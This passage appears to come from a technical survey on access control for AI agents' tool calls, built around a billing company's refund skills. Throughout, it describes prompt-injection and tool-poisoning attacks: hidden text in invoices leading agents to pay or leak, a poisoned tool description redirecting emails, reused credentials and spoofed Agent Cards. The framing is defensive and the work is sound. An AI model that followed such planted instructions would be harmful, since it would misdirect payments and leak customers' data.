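That reply doesn't cover tokens made of text. Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert's argument holds wherever a system can't distinguish passing a capability from passing data, and note that holders of signed certificates can copy them freely. A support agent could paste its refund token into a case note, perhaps prompted by hidden text, and any agent that read the note could then pay the refund. The company should therefore keep tokens out of the model's context.

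*A2ABreak* describes an attack in which a compromised agent in the middle of a chain keeps the credentials it forwards and reuses them later. The paper recommends tying each credential to its sender and intended recipient, much as Tenuo does. This prevents outsiders from using copies, but a dishonest holder can still make calls for someone else.

Key-bound tokens also require more keys. Each agent needs its own, which the company must store safely and replace from time to time. With macaroons, the billing server's secret, K, is especially sensitive because a thief who obtained it could create a token for any refund. Replacing K cancels every outstanding token unless the server accepts the old key for a while.

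### Finding out who can issue refunds

An access control list is better for auditing, since the list for `issue-refund` names everyone who can use that skill. With macaroons, the billing server has a record of the token it issued to the finance agent but not of the narrower copies, because the agent made them without contacting the server.

Designs such as cA2A record each agent that passed a credential along, but the billing server receives that record only when somebody uses the credential, so an unused token held by a forgotten subagent doesn't appear anywhere. Macaroon caveats provide even less information, since the signature doesn't identify who added them.

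Cruz's profile keeps a better record because the authorisation server issues every narrower token itself and links it to the token it came from. This requires an extra request each time an agent delegates part of a job, which adds a delay. The company could accept that delay for refunds and let agents narrow their own tokens for invoice lookups.

### Two agents and one budget

The support agent's ten-minute token allows a £50 refund on invoice 1042 at 10:04 and another at 10:06, because its caveats limit each call but not the total. The billing server can stop the second refund only if it has recorded the first.

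Delegation makes this harder. Suppose the company wants to limit the finance agent to £500 of refunds a day, and the finance agent gives two subagents tokens that each carry the same £500 daily limit. Neither token is broader than the original, but together they allow £1,000. Narrowing ensures that each subagent's limit bᵢ is no larger than the budget B. The company actually needs the total to stay within it:

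b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

Cruz's draft has the same weakness with rate limits, because it counts calls separately for each token. A holder limited to 50 calls an hour could use its token to get two more that expire sooner but have the same limit. While all three are valid, the holder and its helpers could make 150 calls an hour in total.

A shared record of spending keeps subagents within a shared limit only if the server checks and updates it in one step. Otherwise, two subagents might both find £500 remaining and each pay £400. Wei and Xiong prove that a shared limit holds if a ledger reserves the money for each payment in a single indivisible step and refuses the payment if too little remains. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, likewise reserves limited authority before an action takes effect outside the system.

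Several copies of the billing server would all need to share one ledger. Otherwise, a single-use token that reaches two copies at the same moment could be used to pay twice. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) tested a prototype with four parties that rejected 14 of 15 attacks, but the tests did not cover simultaneous replays or servers with several copies.

The finance agent could avoid a shared ledger by giving one subagent £300 of the budget and the other £200. The server would then count each token's spending separately. But the second subagent would have to turn down a £250 refund even if the first had spent nothing.

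## How finely should skills be divided?

The billing company offers three skills, but it could have offered a single `manage-billing` skill, or a separate one for every operation in its billing system. A rule, scope or token can't be more precise than the skill it names unless it also limits the arguments of a call. Narrow skills give an agent less unnecessary authority, but they also mean more rules, more approval requests, and a longer list of tools for the model to choose from.

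### One skill, three skills or 24

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives a simple way to compare grants. Let M(s) be the set of operations that permission s authorises. An agent that holds a set F of permissions can perform every operation in

A(F) = the union of M(s) over all s in F

F is sufficient for a task T if T ⊆ A(F). The excess is whatever is in A(F) but not in T.

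Suppose 12 of the billing system's 24 endpoints read invoices and payments, 8 handle refunds and 4 close accounts. The support agent needs two reading endpoints to check a double payment. The finance agent then needs the same two plus two refund endpoints to pay the refund.

| | One skill | Three skills | 24 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible excess while checking the payment | 22 operations | 10 operations | 0 operations |
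| Permanent grants for both agents | 2 | 4 | 36 |
| Approvals for the refund, at one per skill | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Tools in the finance agent's list | 1 | 3 | 24 |

The excess in the last column is zero only if someone chooses permissions for each task. If the support agent permanently holds all 12 reading skills, its excess is 10 operations, the same as with three skills, but the company has 32 more grants to maintain.

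The single tool in the first column doesn't make the model's choice any easier, because the model still has to specify, presumably in an argument, whether `manage-billing` should fetch an invoice or close an account. A gateway that reads only the tool's name can't tell those two actions apart, so the company has the same problem it had with endpoint rules.

Real applications are larger than this one. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) counted the methods in ten popular applications, which ranged from 32 in Notion to 247 in Slack. They also gave language models a list of planned calls and asked for the smallest set of OAuth scopes that would cover them. Proprietary models such as GPT-5 found that set 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. Errors increased when a plan had several calls or involved several applications.

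Newer models do much better at an easier version of this task. Xu gave six of them lists of sufficient grants that a program had already worked out, so they only had to recognise a narrow one. They picked a grant with no removable excess in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. Both tests measure how well models choose permissions, not how well they pick the right tool from a list of 24.

### Approvals that people stop reading

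Dividing skills finely also tires whoever approves the agent's requests. MiniScope therefore asks for approval by group, treating each OAuth scope as a group of methods. It finds the least permissive set of scopes that covers the agent's plan and asks the user only for those the agent lacks.

Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of requests to a Gmail agent. A language model playing a security-conscious user had to answer about a quarter as many approval requests when methods were grouped as when each method needed separate approval. Even with groups, 18–60% of the agent's requests led to an approval request, depending on the type of user. Simulated users don't get tired, so the study measures how often users are interrupted but not how carefully a person would read each approval request. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that people switch on automatic approval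 because they can't realistically check a stream of low-level calls.

Grouping skills makes some attacks easier. In one of MiniScope's examples, an agent with read-only access to Gmail reads a message that contains an instruction to delete the message after replying. The agent has to ask the user for full access, so the user has a chance to notice the attack. If the user had already granted full access to send a reply, the deletion would have gone through. Zhu and colleagues accept this risk and exclude attacks that stay within a granted group from MiniScope's guarantees.

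Broad groups also lead shipped products to request more access than they need. Zhu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods, although scopes covering 32 would have been enough for the read-only tools it advertised. They found six such cases among the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they checked.

### When no grant is the smallest

The usual advice is to give an agent the least authority that lets it finish its task. Xu tested whether there is always a single least set of permissions, using the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. He generated tasks by grouping related operations and computed every minimal grant for each task. About 30% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, had at least two minimal grants, neither of which contained the other, compared with 3.2% for Google.

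For example, either of two scopes is enough to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. One covers 286 methods in 10 services and lets the agent change data. The other covers 565 methods in 27 services but is read-only. A company worried about damage would choose the second, while one worried about leaks might prefer the first.

Official risk levels are often not enough to choose between permissions. Microsoft gives its highest level, 4, to two permissions that each allow an app to manage certain access grants, although one reaches 355 endpoints and the other 11. Models don't choose reliably either. In 22.1% of the decisions in Xu's test, they chose a grant when another option was at least as safe on all four of his risk measures. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

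These rates describe tasks built from the tables, so agents in real use may meet the problem more or less often.

### A £20 refund and a £20,000 refund

Dividing the billing system into 24 skills still wouldn't separate a £20 refund from a £20,000 one. Both use the same tool, which calls the same endpoint, and only the amount differs. Sharma and colleagues describe this as a problem of operators and operands. An OAuth scope typically covers an operator, such as "transfer", but the user authorised an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about `files.read`, a scope that doesn't specify which documents the agent may read, for what purpose, how many times, or until when.

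GitHub's MCP server checks OAuth scopes in code that runs before the official software kit handles the message. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Scopes Working Group Meeting*, some GitHub scopes match tool calls one to one only if the code also considers the arguments. A table from tool names to scopes is therefore not enough, and the server has to parse each message twice. The working group aims to find a standard way to define and publish the scopes that tools need.

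The billing server would have the same problem if refunds above £50 required a scope called `refund:large`, because it would have to read `amount_pence` before it could determine which scope to require.

The company could instead split the tool into `issue-small-refund`, whose code refuses anything above £50, and `issue-large-refund`. This works well for one important threshold, because any gateway that can read a tool's name can then enforce it. Combining several limits this way takes too many tools. Three bands of amount, four regions and two types of customer would need 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 refund tools. Sharma and colleagues add that some limits depend on values nobody knows in advance, as in "transfer a quarter of my balance".

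### Limits on arguments

A rule on arguments, such as the Cedar rule that caps refunds at £50, can replace many tools. But it needs exact values, which people often don't supply. Auth0 gives the example of a user who refers to "the design channel" when the rule needs the channel's identifier. If software can't find the identifier, Auth0 advises refusing the call and asking the user, because allowing every channel instead would defeat the rule's purpose. An agent told to refund "the customer's last invoice" has the same problem.

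Some limits are too loosely worded for ordinary code to check. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for groups of agents, uses the exact tool name to select a rule and then compares the call's arguments with the scope in that rule. A language model makes the comparisons that code can't and returns "match", "mismatch" or "uncertain". If the model fails to answer, the system records "uncertain" and doesn't treat the failure as permission.

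As with a capped token, a rule that caps refunds limits the loss from each call but doesn't establish the right amount.

### Rich Authorization Requests

OAuth has a standard way to put such limits in a token. *Rich Authorization Requests*, published as RFC 9396, replaces or supplements the list of scopes with structured data. Each entry has a type, and whoever runs the API defines the fields for that type. The company could define one for refunds:

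```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "billing_refund",
    "actions": ["issue-refund"],
    "identifier": "invoice:8841",
    "max_amount": { "currency": "GBP", "value": "50.00" }
  }
]
```

The supervisor could then approve "refund up to £50 on invoice 8841" instead of "issue refunds". The billing server must still compare each call with these fields, and another company's server couldn't interpret `max_amount` unless the two companies had agreed on it.

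Cruz's internet draft lists named actions with constraints in much the same way. It predefines some constraints, which cover request rates, web domains, times, data sizes and several other things, but not amounts of money. The draft also requires action names to match exactly, with no wildcards. A finance agent with 24 skills would therefore need 24 entries in its token, because `refunds.*` wouldn't match anything.

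Sharma and colleagues object that RFC 9396 brings back the problem of approving every step, since each call would need its own entry. That is true if the entry contains exact values, but a maximum, like the one above, can cover several calls. The objection is therefore weaker where somebody can set a sensible limit in advance. It still holds for a refund whose amount depends on an earlier lookup. IETF's draft *OAuth Mission* (2026) objects instead that an `authorization_details` entry describes the authority but not the task it serves, and that the entry has no lifecycle of its own. The draft proposes a separate record for an approved task.

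### Progent's rules, step by step

Writing rules on arguments for every task by hand would take far too long. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write them and use ordinary code to enforce them. Suppose a finance employee tells the agent to refund the overpayment on invoice 8841:

1. The policy model reads the employee's request and the list of tools. It allows `look-up-invoice` and `issue-refund`, both only for invoice 8841.
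2. The agent looks up the invoice and finds an overpayment of £40. The policy model proposes limiting the refund to that amount.
3. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares the old policy P with the new policy P′. Every call that P′ allows was already allowed, so A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and the change takes effect automatically.
4. Hidden text in the invoice asks for a refund on invoice 1042. If this fools the policy model, it proposes a rule for that refund too. The solver finds a call that P didn't allow, so the change needs approval.

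The solver compares sets of calls and has no information about what the customer is owed. If the hidden text had instead changed the overpayment to £4,000, the policy model could have limited the refund to £4,000 in step 2. That limit is also a narrowing, so it would have taken effect without approval. A fixed cap set by the company would help, and Progent supports such permanent rules, which the model can't override.

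Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while reading text that may contain hidden instructions. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies. The researchers wrote one general rule themselves to allow harmless read-only tools.

| Who writes and changes the policy | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No policy | 39.9% |
| The model writes it once, from the user's request | 2.5% |
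| The model also updates it, and every expansion gets automatic approval | 1.0% |
| A person also reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the benefit came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it had read anything an attacker could change. Agents with model-written policies completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents with no policy. On a second benchmark, ASB, model-written policies cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, and handwritten rules cut it to zero.

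The researchers also tried a defence that works only on tool names. A model picks the tools a task needs, and the agent loses access to the rest. This defence let through more attacks than Progent and blocked more legitimate work, because it could only keep or remove a whole tool, regardless of the arguments. This is the most direct evidence here that names alone are too coarse, although the two defences also differ in other ways.

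Only 6% of policy updates were expansions that would need approval, but in the safest setup a person also reads the first policy for every task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that handwritten policies are prone to error and that hostile text could cause an update to loosen the limits. Progent's approval step guards against loosened limits only if someone reads the request.

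### The same request with a broad and a narrow token

In a test like Progent's, the agent may behave differently on each run, so it can be hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from the rules. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) removed that uncertainty by recording each request a model made after reading hostile text and submitting the identical request under different tokens. One token allowed any action, while the others allowed only the actions and resources the task needed.

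The main experiment tested five small models, run locally, on 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. With the broad token, the service carried out a harmful request in 8.9% to 37.8% of valid decisions, depending on the model. With narrow permissions, it carried out no harmful requests and never blocked a permitted one.

Any correct check would also have scored zero, because Hagverdiyev counted a request as out of bounds if it wasn't on the task's list of permitted actions and resources, and the narrow tokens enforced the same list. The more useful finding is that the five models made 2,054 out-of-bounds requests in total. The service would have carried out 1,649 of them under the broad token.

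Hagverdiyev wrote the lists himself, so the experiment doesn't show whether software could have produced them. In a small extension with AgentDojo tasks, narrow permissions reduced successful attacks from 11 in 24 runs to none. The agents were weak under either setup, completing 6 of the 24 tasks with narrow permissions and 5 with the broad token.

### Can a model choose permissions for each task?

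*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) tested this step at the authorisation server. A trusted proxy sends the server the user's original request. When the agent asks for access to a tool, a language model compares the user's request with the tool's name and description and decides whether the task needs that tool. The researchers generated tasks from the tools of 12 real MCP servers and mixed in requests for the wrong tools.

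| Tools the task needs | Needed tools the model approved | Approved tools the task needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 93% |
| Two | 82% | 89% |
| Three | 57% | 81% |

A task usually fails if the agent lacks any of its tools. If the three decisions were independent, an agent would get all three tools only 0.57³ ≈ 19% of the time. El Helou and colleagues analysed the combined effect and put under-scoping on these tasks at 78%. The wording of the request matters a great deal. On a public dataset whose tasks read more like lists of steps, the model approved 86% of the needed tools even when a task needed three. "Refund the £40 overpaid on invoice 8841" should therefore be safer to authorise automatically than "please sort this out". The model was GPT-4o, so a current one would probably do better.

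Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, combined roles with a small model that uses a task's text to predict which permissions it needs. He trained the model on 500 tasks from a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions, then tested it on 100 others. Role limits alone removed 27.9% of the authority agents would have had with every permission, counting riskier permissions more heavily. Adding the model raised that to 84.4%.

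The 84.4% includes permissions that the small model removed by mistake. It removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, more than twice the 10% limit Noyan had set in advance for practical use. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary permission in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model.

Noyan also tried banning risky combinations of permissions. Without the model, these bans removed 11.5–13.6% of the authority in three departments but blocked 6–31% of their legitimate tasks. His permissions were too broad for these bans. For example, a ban on reading a database and sending outside email in the same task would stop a customer newsletter as well as a leak. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which proves properties of a system with similar bans, notes that the system's protection is only as precise as its categories of action.

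Training may help a model limit what each subagent can access. *From Procedures to Permissions* describes a model trained to choose permissions for subagents. In a case study about a disputed land boundary, the trained model gave the image, survey and legal analysts narrower sets of tools and folders than the untrained model did, and the agents still finished the task.

### Checking a call against the user's own words

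Sharma and colleagues avoid choosing permissions in advance. In their system, PAuth, each server receives the user's task and works out which calls to expect. For "refund whatever the customer overpaid on invoice 8841", the billing server might expect:

issue-refund(8841, paid(8841) − due(8841))

If the customer paid £80 and owed £40, the server allows a refund of £40 and refuses one of £41. When a value comes from another server, that server signs it together with a record of how it was produced, so the agent can't substitute its own number. A language model translates the task once, and ordinary code checks the calls. Any unexpected call goes to the user for approval.

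PAuth allowed all 100 legitimate tasks in its own benchmark and blocked all 634 altered calls, many of which used the right tool with the wrong arguments. Forty-four of the tasks needed at least three calls, so approving each call by hand would have been tedious.

These results depend on strong assumptions: that the task is unambiguous, that the user has read it carefully, and that every server can run a language model that translates it correctly. A request to "sort out" a complaint is too ambiguous to meet the first. PAuth also discloses the task to every server involved, which a company might not want if some of the servers belong to other firms.

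### Where endpoint rules remain the better choice

If an API is stable and gives each action its own path, as Stripe's does, existing network software can enforce a rule for each action. Keeping a separate set of skill names matched to those paths would take work. Zhu and colleagues had to maintain a list linking each MCP tool to its API methods, because the names didn't always match and one tool could call several methods.

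Endpoint rules also apply to requests that bypass named tools, such as those an agent sends from a web browser or a command line. This is why Zhou and Zhang (2026), in their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point to systems that control web requests and running processes. One of them, ceLLMate, intercepts the requests a browser sends. Its precision depends on how well a company can express its rules in terms of web requests. This is easy when an action has its own request, such as `DELETE /accounts/{id}`, and hard when a site sends every action to one address.

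The billing company can use both kinds of rule. A gateway can match the names of the company's three skills and cap refunds by amount. An endpoint rule can let the program behind `look-up-invoice` send only GET requests to the billing system, so that program couldn't issue a refund even if somebody had put the wrong code behind the name.

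## When does a skill's name misstate what will happen?

The effect of a rule that allows `look-up-invoice` depends on the code behind that name. Before the company wrote the rule, someone had probably read one server's description of the tool and tried one version of it. Neither MCP nor A2A requires the server, the description or the code to stay the same. Even if nothing changes, two skills that each do exactly what their names suggest can cause harm together.

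### Two servers with the same tool name

The Model Context Protocol defines a tool's name as its unique identifier, but nobody coordinates names between servers. Suppose the finance agent connects to the billing server and to an accounting add-on from a public registry, and both offer a tool named `issue-refund`. A rule that matches only the tool's name applies to both tools.

The usual defence is to add the server's name as a prefix, as in `billing.issue-refund`. This works only if every component uses the prefix. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested four desktop applications that use MCP. One of them, Cursor, added prefixes to distinguish two servers' `send_email` tools but ignored them when it made the call. It always ran the tool whose server came first in its configuration file, even if the model had chosen the other one. Li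 and Gao reported the problem, so Cursor may have fixed it since.

Prefixes don't help a model choose between similar names. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, gives the example of a malicious `generate_support_incident` that a model could choose instead of the real `create_support_ticket`. A gateway with an exact list of approved names would block the malicious tool. It would also block a name containing Unicode characters that resemble ordinary letters, unless an administrator had copied that name into the list.

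The server behind a qualified name can also change. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared the registry records of 8,900 MCP servers that had published more than one version. Of these, 370 had moved their remote address to a different host under the same registry name. Most were probably routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a migration from a takeover. Takeovers are a realistic risk because Li and Gao found 212 registry listings that pointed to deleted GitHub accounts, which anyone could register again. Kraishan recommends that clients record the host when they first connect and alert the user if it changes.

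### What a signature on an Agent Card proves

Fu, Chen and colleagues, in *Safeguarding AI Agents*, describe an attacker who copies a genuine A2A Agent Card and changes the address and parts of the skill descriptions. A client that chooses agents by their skills could then send its refund requests to the attacker.

Operators can sign their cards to prevent this. Version 1.0 of A2A sets out an exact method, which Ghumare explains:

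1. The operator's software puts the card into a standard form, with fixed rules for the order of fields and for spacing, so that the same card always produces the same bytes.
2. It signs those bytes with the operator's private key and adds the signature to the card. The signature names the key and can include a web address for the matching public key.
3. The client puts the card it received into the same standard form and checks the signature with the public key.

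The signature check fails if an attacker changes the address or a skill's description. A successful check shows that someone with the private key signed this exact card.

The client still has to find out who holds the key. An attacker could sign the copied card with a new key and include the address of the matching public key, and the check would succeed. The client therefore needs its own list of trusted signers. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, from a gateway vendor, adds that the client needs rules for obtaining keys and handling revoked ones. Signing is also optional, so an attacker could remove the signature if the client accepts unsigned cards.

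A signature proves where the card came from, but the agent's behaviour can change without any change to the card. The signature remains valid even if the operator replaces the code for `look-up-invoice` or an attacker breaks into the server. If a skill's description contains hostile instructions aimed at the client's model, the signature covers those too, and confirms only that the signer approved them.

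### Tools that change after approval

MCP lets servers change their tools while clients are connected. The server sends a notification, the client fetches the new list, and the model uses the new definitions. No step requires anyone to approve the change.

A small change to a tool's arguments can make an access rule inadequate even though the tool's name stays the same. In version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, an MCP server, the tool `execute_command` accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the caller choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) points out that every old call still worked, but that a rule about safe commands might have been written for a particular shell. Similarly, the billing server could add an optional `payout_account` argument to `issue-refund`. A rule that capped refunds at £50 would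 still allow a £40 refund to a stranger's account.

Developers usually check whether an update breaks existing calls. Let S be the set of calls that the old definition accepts and S′ the set that the new one accepts. The update is compatible if

S ⊆ S′

For an existing approval to remain safe, the inclusion has to run the other way:

S′ ⊆ S

Adding `payout_account` passes the compatibility test but fails the safety test. Default values also have to stay the same, because changing one may change the result of a call that leaves out that argument.

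SchemaCaps applies a more detailed version of the safety test, and asks for a new approval when a tool's inputs widen or when it can't tell whether they have. Ameur and colleagues tried it on 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers and compared it with simpler rules:

| When the client asks for new approval | Requests | Compatible updates that widened inputs without a request |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 | 0 |
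| The inputs change | 1,197 | 0 |
| Old calls might stop working | 617 | 412 |
| The inputs may have widened (SchemaCaps) | 645 | 0 |

Most of the 412 updates were probably harmless. The researchers judged that at least 76 added or widened an argument that could affect, for example, where data goes or what an action applies to. SchemaCaps would have prompted users for about 17 approvals per server over 21 months, and nobody has tested how carefully people would read them. SchemaCaps also does not check for changes to descriptions, which a client would detect if it recorded a hash of the whole definition.

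Existing products rarely make any of these checks. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight clients, software kits and scanners in September 2026. They could determine the behaviour of six, and none of those required new approval when a tool's inputs widened. VS Code, for example, stores approvals under an identifier based on the tool's name, so they remain valid after the inputs change. Kraishan found that the public registry doesn't record tool definitions, so clients can't look up the old definition there either.

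None of these rules can detect a change in a tool's code if its definition stays the same. If the tool runs on the company's own machine, the company can pin the version and check a hash of the package, but it can't do this for a tool on somebody else's server because it never receives the code.

*ProbeID* (2026) tests a tool's behaviour by recording its answers to sample calls, then repeating the calls later and comparing the results. It reports that in a simulated attack, where tools turned malicious after approval, these checks reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. In a separate test on 16 servers, seven tools began giving different answers although every server still reported the same version. One of the seven gave readings of current conditions, so its answers were supposed to change.

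Calling a skill every morning to check that it still works suits lookups better than refunds, since the company can't pay a customer each time it tests `issue-refund`. It could use a test invoice, but a malicious server might recognise the invoice and work correctly only for that call.

### Descriptions that mislead the model

A model chooses tools by their names, descriptions and inputs, without seeing their code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool that also saves the user's query, updates a profile and reports the query to an analytics service. A skill named `look-up-invoice` could likewise save and report customers' names, and a rule that treated the skill as read-only would allow this.

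The researchers count a tool as inconsistent if its function differs from its description or if it has effects the description leaves out. With F for functions and E for effects, that means

F(actual) ≠ F(described), or E(actual) ⊄ E(described)

A language model compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. To reduce bias from the wording of the question, it was asked both whether each pair was consistent and whether it was inconsistent, and a further step settled disagreements. This process found inconsistencies in 9.93% of the tools. Most were mismatches in function, especially descriptions that overstated what the code did. Such a mismatch can lead a model to choose the wrong tool, but it's usually less dangerous than a hidden payment or disclosure.

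A company can run a similar check before it approves a tool if it can get the source code. It can also block undeclared actions by tools running on its own machines, as AgentBound's containers do. It can do neither when another company runs the server and keeps the code private.

A tool's description can also change how the model uses a different tool. Li and Gao gave an `add` tool, which adds two numbers, a description that told the model to use an attacker's address as the recipient whenever it called `send_email`. The model didn't need to call `add` for this to work. In most tests with Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, another server's genuine email tool sent the message to the attacker. The tests used 2025 models, and current ones may resist better. But a rule that allows `send_email` by name would not block the call, because the name was correct and only the recipient was wrong.

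Scanners can search descriptions for such instructions, and a hash of the description would reveal an instruction added later. Kraishan found no openly malicious descriptions in the code of 14,353 servers, which suggests that crude attacks of this kind are rare in the public registry. His scanner matched patterns in the text, so it could have missed disguised instructions. It is safer to also limit the arguments and keep untrusted servers' descriptions out of the context in which the model prepares a payment.

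### Permitted skills that leak data together

Suppose the support agent may use `look-up-invoice` and `send-message`. It reads an email with hidden instructions and follows them, looking up a customer's invoice and sending it to a stranger. The agent has permission to use both tools, and each does what its name says. The harm comes from passing data from one to the other.

Like Noyan's bans on risky pairs of permissions, a ban on this combination would block legitimate work, such as sending customers their own invoices. To tell legitimate uses from risky ones, the company has to track where the data came from and where it may go.

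One way is to attach a label to each piece of data that lists its permitted recipients, and to combine the labels whenever the agent combines the data. Let R(v) be the set of people who may receive v. A summary made from v₁ and v₂ may go only to

R(v₁) ∩ R(v₂)

If invoice 8841 may go to customer A and the finance team, and invoice 1042 to customer B and the finance team, a summary of both may go only to the finance team. Software outside the model checks each message against a label that lists who may receive the data, so text hidden in an invoice can't change the list. Wei and Xiong name several research systems that track labelled data this way, including CaMeL and Fides.

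A language model writes new text based on everything in its context, so ordinary software can't easily tell which invoice influenced a particular sentence. The cautious assumption is that anything the model writes is subject to the restrictions on everything it has read. Under that assumption, an agent that had read 20 customers' invoices could write only to the finance team. To avoid this, the company could start a fresh context for each customer or let an authorised person release a particular message.

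Labels can also disappear when data moves between systems, because neither MCP nor A2A has a standard field for them. Wei and Xiong propose that when labels are missing, the receiving checkpoint apply every restriction the data might have picked up. This is safe but could block a lot of ordinary work.

### Listing effects instead of interfaces

Wei and Xiong argue that companies should stop basing authority on interfaces, such as tool names, and base it on consequences instead. A company cares about who sees its data, what changes in its records and how much money it spends. Those concerns stay the same when a server renames a tool or replaces its code.

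They define an effect as an action on a resource, with recipients and an amount where these apply. Before the support agent starts work on a double payment, the company might grant this set of effects, C:

- Read invoice 8841.
- Pay up to £50 to the customer on that invoice.
- Record the payment in the ledger.

Effects also help in comparing two plans for the same job. An agent could summarise an invoice on the company's own machine or send it to an outside service. A list of effects would show that the second plan discloses the invoice to another firm, while a list of required tools might not.

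The checkpoint needs to know what a call can do before it runs. For this, Wei and Xiong use an *effect contract*, a signed list of every effect that a call might have, including effects on other companies. For a call c, they write the contract as κ(c). The checkpoint allows the call only if

κ(c) ⊆ C

The contract for a £40 refund on invoice 8841 would include a payment of £40 to the customer. If the billing server also sends the customer's name to a fraud-checking firm, the contract must include that disclosure. C doesn't allow the disclosure, so the checkpoint refuses the call until somebody with authority adds it to C. A rule that matched the name `issue-refund` would not have checked for the disclosure.

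The contract must also account for the arguments. If the billing server can certify only what refunds do in general, its contract might be "pay any amount to any customer". That goes beyond C, so the checkpoint would refuse the £40 refund even though it was within the limit.

### The theorem and its assumption

Wei and Xiong prove that no effect can fall outside C under two conditions. Every contract must list all the effects its call can have, and every effect must pass a checkpoint that applies the rule above. If e is an effect of call c, then

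e ∈ Effects(c) ⊆ κ(c) ⊆ C

The first inclusion is the assumption that the contract is true, and the second is what the checkpoint checks. The proof is sound but short, because it assumes most of what it needs. For the weather tool with the hidden analytics report, the first inclusion would fail if the contract only repeated the tool's description. The checkpoint would then approve the call with no sign of a problem.

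A second theorem covers restrictions that get lost between checkpoints. Suppose the company permits refunds of up to £50 on invoice 8841, but its gateway turns that permission into a token with the scope `refund:create`. The invoice and the limit have disappeared. Let A be the effects that the first checkpoint permits, B the effects that the company wants the second to permit, and B′ the effects that the second permits after the translation. When restrictions disappear, B′ is larger than B, and the two checkpoints together allow

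A ∩ B′

In general, they enforce the intended A ∩ B only if the translation preserves every restriction. The theorem gives protocol designers something definite to test, but neither MCP nor A2A currently carries all the information it requires.

Wei and Xiong haven't measured a deployment, but they propose metrics for doing so, such as the share of granted effects that an agent uses. They don't estimate what the contracts, checkpoints and shared records would cost to run. They compared 55 existing systems with their model and found none that covered all of it.

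### Who will write the contracts?

A gateway can already read a tool's name from an MCP request, but the request doesn't list the tool's effects, so somebody has to work out what the code does, write it down and keep that description current. Wei and Xiong would let either the service's operator or an auditor authorised by the operator sign the service's contracts. Each contract would apply to one version of the service and go into a public log, so that an operator couldn't secretly give different customers different contracts.

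These measures make a false contract easier to trace but don't correct it. The checkpoint also relies on the version the service reports, so a dishonest operator could change the code and keep reporting the old version. ProbeID's results show that a tool's answers can change under the same version number even without an attack.

Experience with self-declared permissions gives some reason to doubt that signed contracts would be accurate. Pandey and colleagues found that skill packages on the marketplace ClawHub declared tools about twice as often as those on skillsmp, but 88% of ClawHub's declarations were incomplete, compared with 31% on skillsmp. These declarations don't restrict what a skill can do, though, and developers might take more care with a signed contract that could block their own tools.

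ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to 2024, are a closer precedent. Li and colleagues describe them as the only widely used extension system for language models that limited each extension to a declared, reviewable set of operations. OpenAI reviewed each plugin before publication, but writing the declaration took programming skill, and few developers and users adopted plugins. The declaration covered the operations ChatGPT could request, but not everything the plugin provider's server did with the data.

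### Using names to look up effects

The billing company doesn't have to choose between names and effects, because a tool's name can be the key that the gateway uses to find its contract. For a £40 refund, the checks could work like this:

1. The gateway reads the server and tool name from the request. If the caller has no permission for `issue-refund`, the call ends here and the gateway needs no contract.
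2. It compares the tool's current definition with the approved one. If the inputs have widened, it suspends the tool until somebody has reviewed the change and updated the contract.
3. It finds the contract for that server, tool and version, and fills in the invoice and the amount from the request.
4. It checks the resulting effects against what the company has granted for this task, and checks any labels on the data.

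The company could start with rough contracts. Wei and Xiong suggest treating an OAuth scope as a very broad contract, with a table at the gateway that translates each scope into effects. A permission for a tool's name could work the same way. The company could then write precise contracts for the few skills that pay money, disclose data or delete records, and leave the rest under ordinary name rules. Wei and Xiong would also require fresh approval from a person for irreversible effects, such as payments and disclosures.

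The company has the code for its own three skills, so it can write and test their contracts. It can also enforce parts of them. For example, if the contract for `look-up-invoice` lists no outside disclosure, the company can run that skill in a container with no outside connections. It can't do this for a skill that runs on another firm's server. A signed contract from that firm would identify who made the promise, but the company would still have to trust the firm to keep it.
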